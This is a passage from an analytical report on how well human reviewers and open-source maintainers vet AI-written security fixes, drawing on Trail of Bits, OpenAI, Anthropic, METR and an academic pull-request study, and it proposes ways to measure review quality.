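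Specialists also write the fixes in Patch the Planet, a programme in which Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities in open-source projects and submit fixes to the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests (proposed changes) in the first week. Projects had already merged 37 of them.

Many of the 37 accepted pull requests added tests, scanning tools or ordinary features rather than AI security fixes, and Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been fixes. Its public list (Trail of Bits, 2026) also includes eight fixes for aiohttp, a Python networking library, that the project's own maintainers wrote. Trail of Bits had reported the flaws privately, and the maintainers merged the fixes within hours.

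By November 2026 the programme covered 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 reported issues, of which 679 had a patch and 1,376 were waiting for one. Projects had merged 472 of the patches (70%), and the other 207 were still open. Because every patch is counted as either merged or open, any refused patches must have been left out, or their issues returned to the 1,376. The 70% therefore excludes refused patches, and the programme's acceptance rate could be lower.

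An earlier version of the dashboard, from late October, lists individual findings. Trail of Bits notes there that the total includes reports the engineers closed during triage. Dozens of entries concern Scapy, a Python tool for reading and building network traffic, and describe much the same failure, in which a short or malformed message in one protocol or another stops the whole recording. Nearly every entry has a pull request.

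The list doesn't show how those pull requests relate to each other. They may all share one root-cause fix, a change to Scapy's shared recording code that lets it survive any faulty message. Or each may repair the handling of one protocol, in which case the next protocol somebody tests may fail in the same way. The second approach would produce many more merged patches, so the number of merged patches is a poor measure of how thorough the fix is.

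Maintainers' comments on the programme are very favourable, but the company chose which ones to publish. One maintainer wrote that the findings "came with working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side". The dashboard would count such a patch as merged even though the maintainers had changed it first. Readers can't tell whether the tweaks concerned style or security.

Trail of Bits says it has real-world data on the quality of human and agent patches from its consulting work and from this programme, which could replace the assumed *w* in the bound. The company has also released two plugins that let engineers hand patch development and checks for broken behaviour to agents, so some of the specialists' own checking is now being automated.

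### Reviewing findings and reviewing fixes

The two AI companies that describe human review in most detail apply it mainly to vulnerability reports rather than patches. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. The same engineers then developed the patches, and the maintainers decided what to deploy. OpenAI doesn't mention a second specialist trying to break the finished patch.

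As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real and rejected 165 (9.4%). They agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%.

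These verdicts show that specialists do overrule an AI system's output. But a bug report is easier to test than a fix, because reproducing the crash proves the report right, and no comparable test exists for fixes.

Anthropic depends mostly on project maintainers for the fixes. By May 2026 they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs it had reported, taking two weeks per bug on average. Several said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also had to use Claude to scan for some of the patches because projects don't always announce them.

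In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This was faster than open-source patching because the customers were mostly fixing their own code and didn't need an outside maintainer to agree. Anthropic doesn't report who reviewed those fixes, how many proposals the customers rejected or how many of the accepted fixes were correct. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, and the company is discussing with third parties how to scale up the patching and reviewing of open-source software.

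### What maintainers accept

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied decisions by maintainers who weren't part of any company's programme. They started with 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, nearly all in the first seven months of 2025. They searched these for security terms and used a language model to discard irrelevant results, leaving 675. Maintainers had merged 354 (52.4%) and closed 219 without merging (32.4%), and 102 were still open.

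The researchers also ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the change. An alert that appears only afterwards may mean that the pull request added a flaw. Adding up their figures for each agent gives this comparison:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new Semgrep alert | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13% |
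| Still open | 102 | 24 | 24% |

Of the changes they had decided on, maintainers rejected 36% of those with new alerts (29 of 80) and 39% of those without (190 of 493). If a new alert is a sign of a wrong fix, the maintainers showed no skill at spotting wrong fixes.

The measure is crude. Semgrep's default rules flag plenty of harmless code, so a maintainer who looked at an alert and ignored it may have been right. Like other scanners, Semgrep would also miss most partial fixes. Some of the 675 may not be vulnerability fixes at all. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the language model's selection, but the paper gives their agreement as a kappa of 0.79 in one place and 0.62 in another.

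The reasons for rejection are more informative. Two researchers read the discussion of all 219 closed pull requests:

| Reason for closing | Share |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| Inactivity, often closed by a bot | 12.3% |
| Adds bugs or breaks other code | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 5.9% |
| Adds nothing useful | 5.5% |
| Somebody else had already fixed it | 5.0% |
| Failed or missing tests | 4.1% |
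| Style or formatting | 3.7% |
| Distrust of AI-written code | 1.8% |
| Other or unclear reasons | 12.4% |

None of the 14 categories in the full list covers fixes that fail to close the vulnerability. Maintainers who noticed a partial fix would probably be counted under "adds bugs" or "poor design", or in the large group that gave no reason. But the researchers added two categories for recurring complaints, so they would probably have added another if maintainers had often written that an attacker could get around the fix.

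Much of what did predict acceptance had little to do with the patch. After adjustment for other factors, submitters whose earlier pull requests had all succeeded had about ten times the odds of a merge compared with submitters who had no successes. Projects that merged most proposals also merged most of these. Pull requests that included test code had about half the odds of the others, which is surprising if maintainers value evidence that a fix works. Good explanations didn't seem to help either, as maintainers accepted 46% of the commits whose messages covered both what had changed and why, and 58% of the rest.

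Maintainers also sometimes reject patches that their own projects have already merged. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for ordinary bugs and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. A rejection can therefore reflect a different reviewer or a stricter mood as well as a fault in the patch, so METR reports the AI patches' acceptance as a percentage of this 68% baseline.

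Acceptance is also an unreliable measure of a fix's security. A maintainer who merges a security fix has judged it good enough for the project, given its style, its tests and the time available. That judgement includes security, but merge statistics don't show how thoroughly the maintainer checked it. Some maintainers run the exploit and look for other exploits before merging, while others only check that the automatic tests passed.

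### Accepted fixes that later failed

The most direct evidence about flaws that reviewers miss would be AI security fixes that people reviewed, accepted and later found to be incomplete. None of the companies describes such a case, and there seems to be no well-documented public one.

Some accepted human fixes have failed in this way. In flyingpenguin's reading of the 1Password paper, the researchers could check a human fix in only two codebases, the Linux kernel and freenginx, and both fixes were defective. They examined these fixes because they were studying those vulnerabilities in depth. Hardly anyone has examined a merged AI fix as closely.

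Even if AI fixes were no worse than human ones, there should be incomplete ones by now. At the 7% rate that Lbath and colleagues cite for human fixes, about 75 of Chrome's 1,072 fixes and five of CodeMender's first 72 would be incomplete. The absence of public cases probably has several causes:

- **Time.** The gap in the plexus-utils fix went unnoticed for more than nine years, and most of the AI fixes are less than a year old.
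- **Authorship.** Once an engineer has edited and submitted a patch, as at Mozilla, the project's history may not record that a model drafted it.
- **Labelling.** Someone who finds the route that a fix left open usually reports a new vulnerability. Unless they look up the earlier fix, nobody connects the two.
- **Monitoring.** Google monitors Chrome's release branch for new crashes and regressions, and a partial fix need not cause either.

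An unnoticed partial fix can also help attackers. Google points out that once a Chrome fix appears in the public code, attackers can study it and exploit the bug before users have updated. If the fix is partial, the published change shows attackers where to look, and even users who update aren't fully protected.

Companies already have most of what they need to look for such failures. For Patch the Planet, OpenAI describes a system that takes past vulnerabilities, extracts the pattern behind each one and searches other code for related flaws. Other agents filter out false alarms and duplicates, and engineers confirm the rest. Trail of Bits built it in a day with Codex and found that almost everything it reported was worth reading. The same system could search programs changed by AI fixes for attack routes that the fixes left open. Chrome's scanners check every proposed change for new vulnerabilities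 and blocked more than 20 in May 2026, which should help catch fixes that add flaws.

A company could also measure its reviewers directly by drawing 100 accepted fixes at random and giving each to a specialist who hadn't seen it, with a day to break it. If the specialists broke none, the true share of fixes that such a specialist could break would very probably be below 3%. If they broke 13, the company would have a direct estimate of about 13%, rather than only the bound above. To learn the detection rate as well, it would have to add known wrong fixes to the ordinary queue, along with correct ones that look suspicious, and count which ones the reviewers reject. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by putting fake weapons in luggage.
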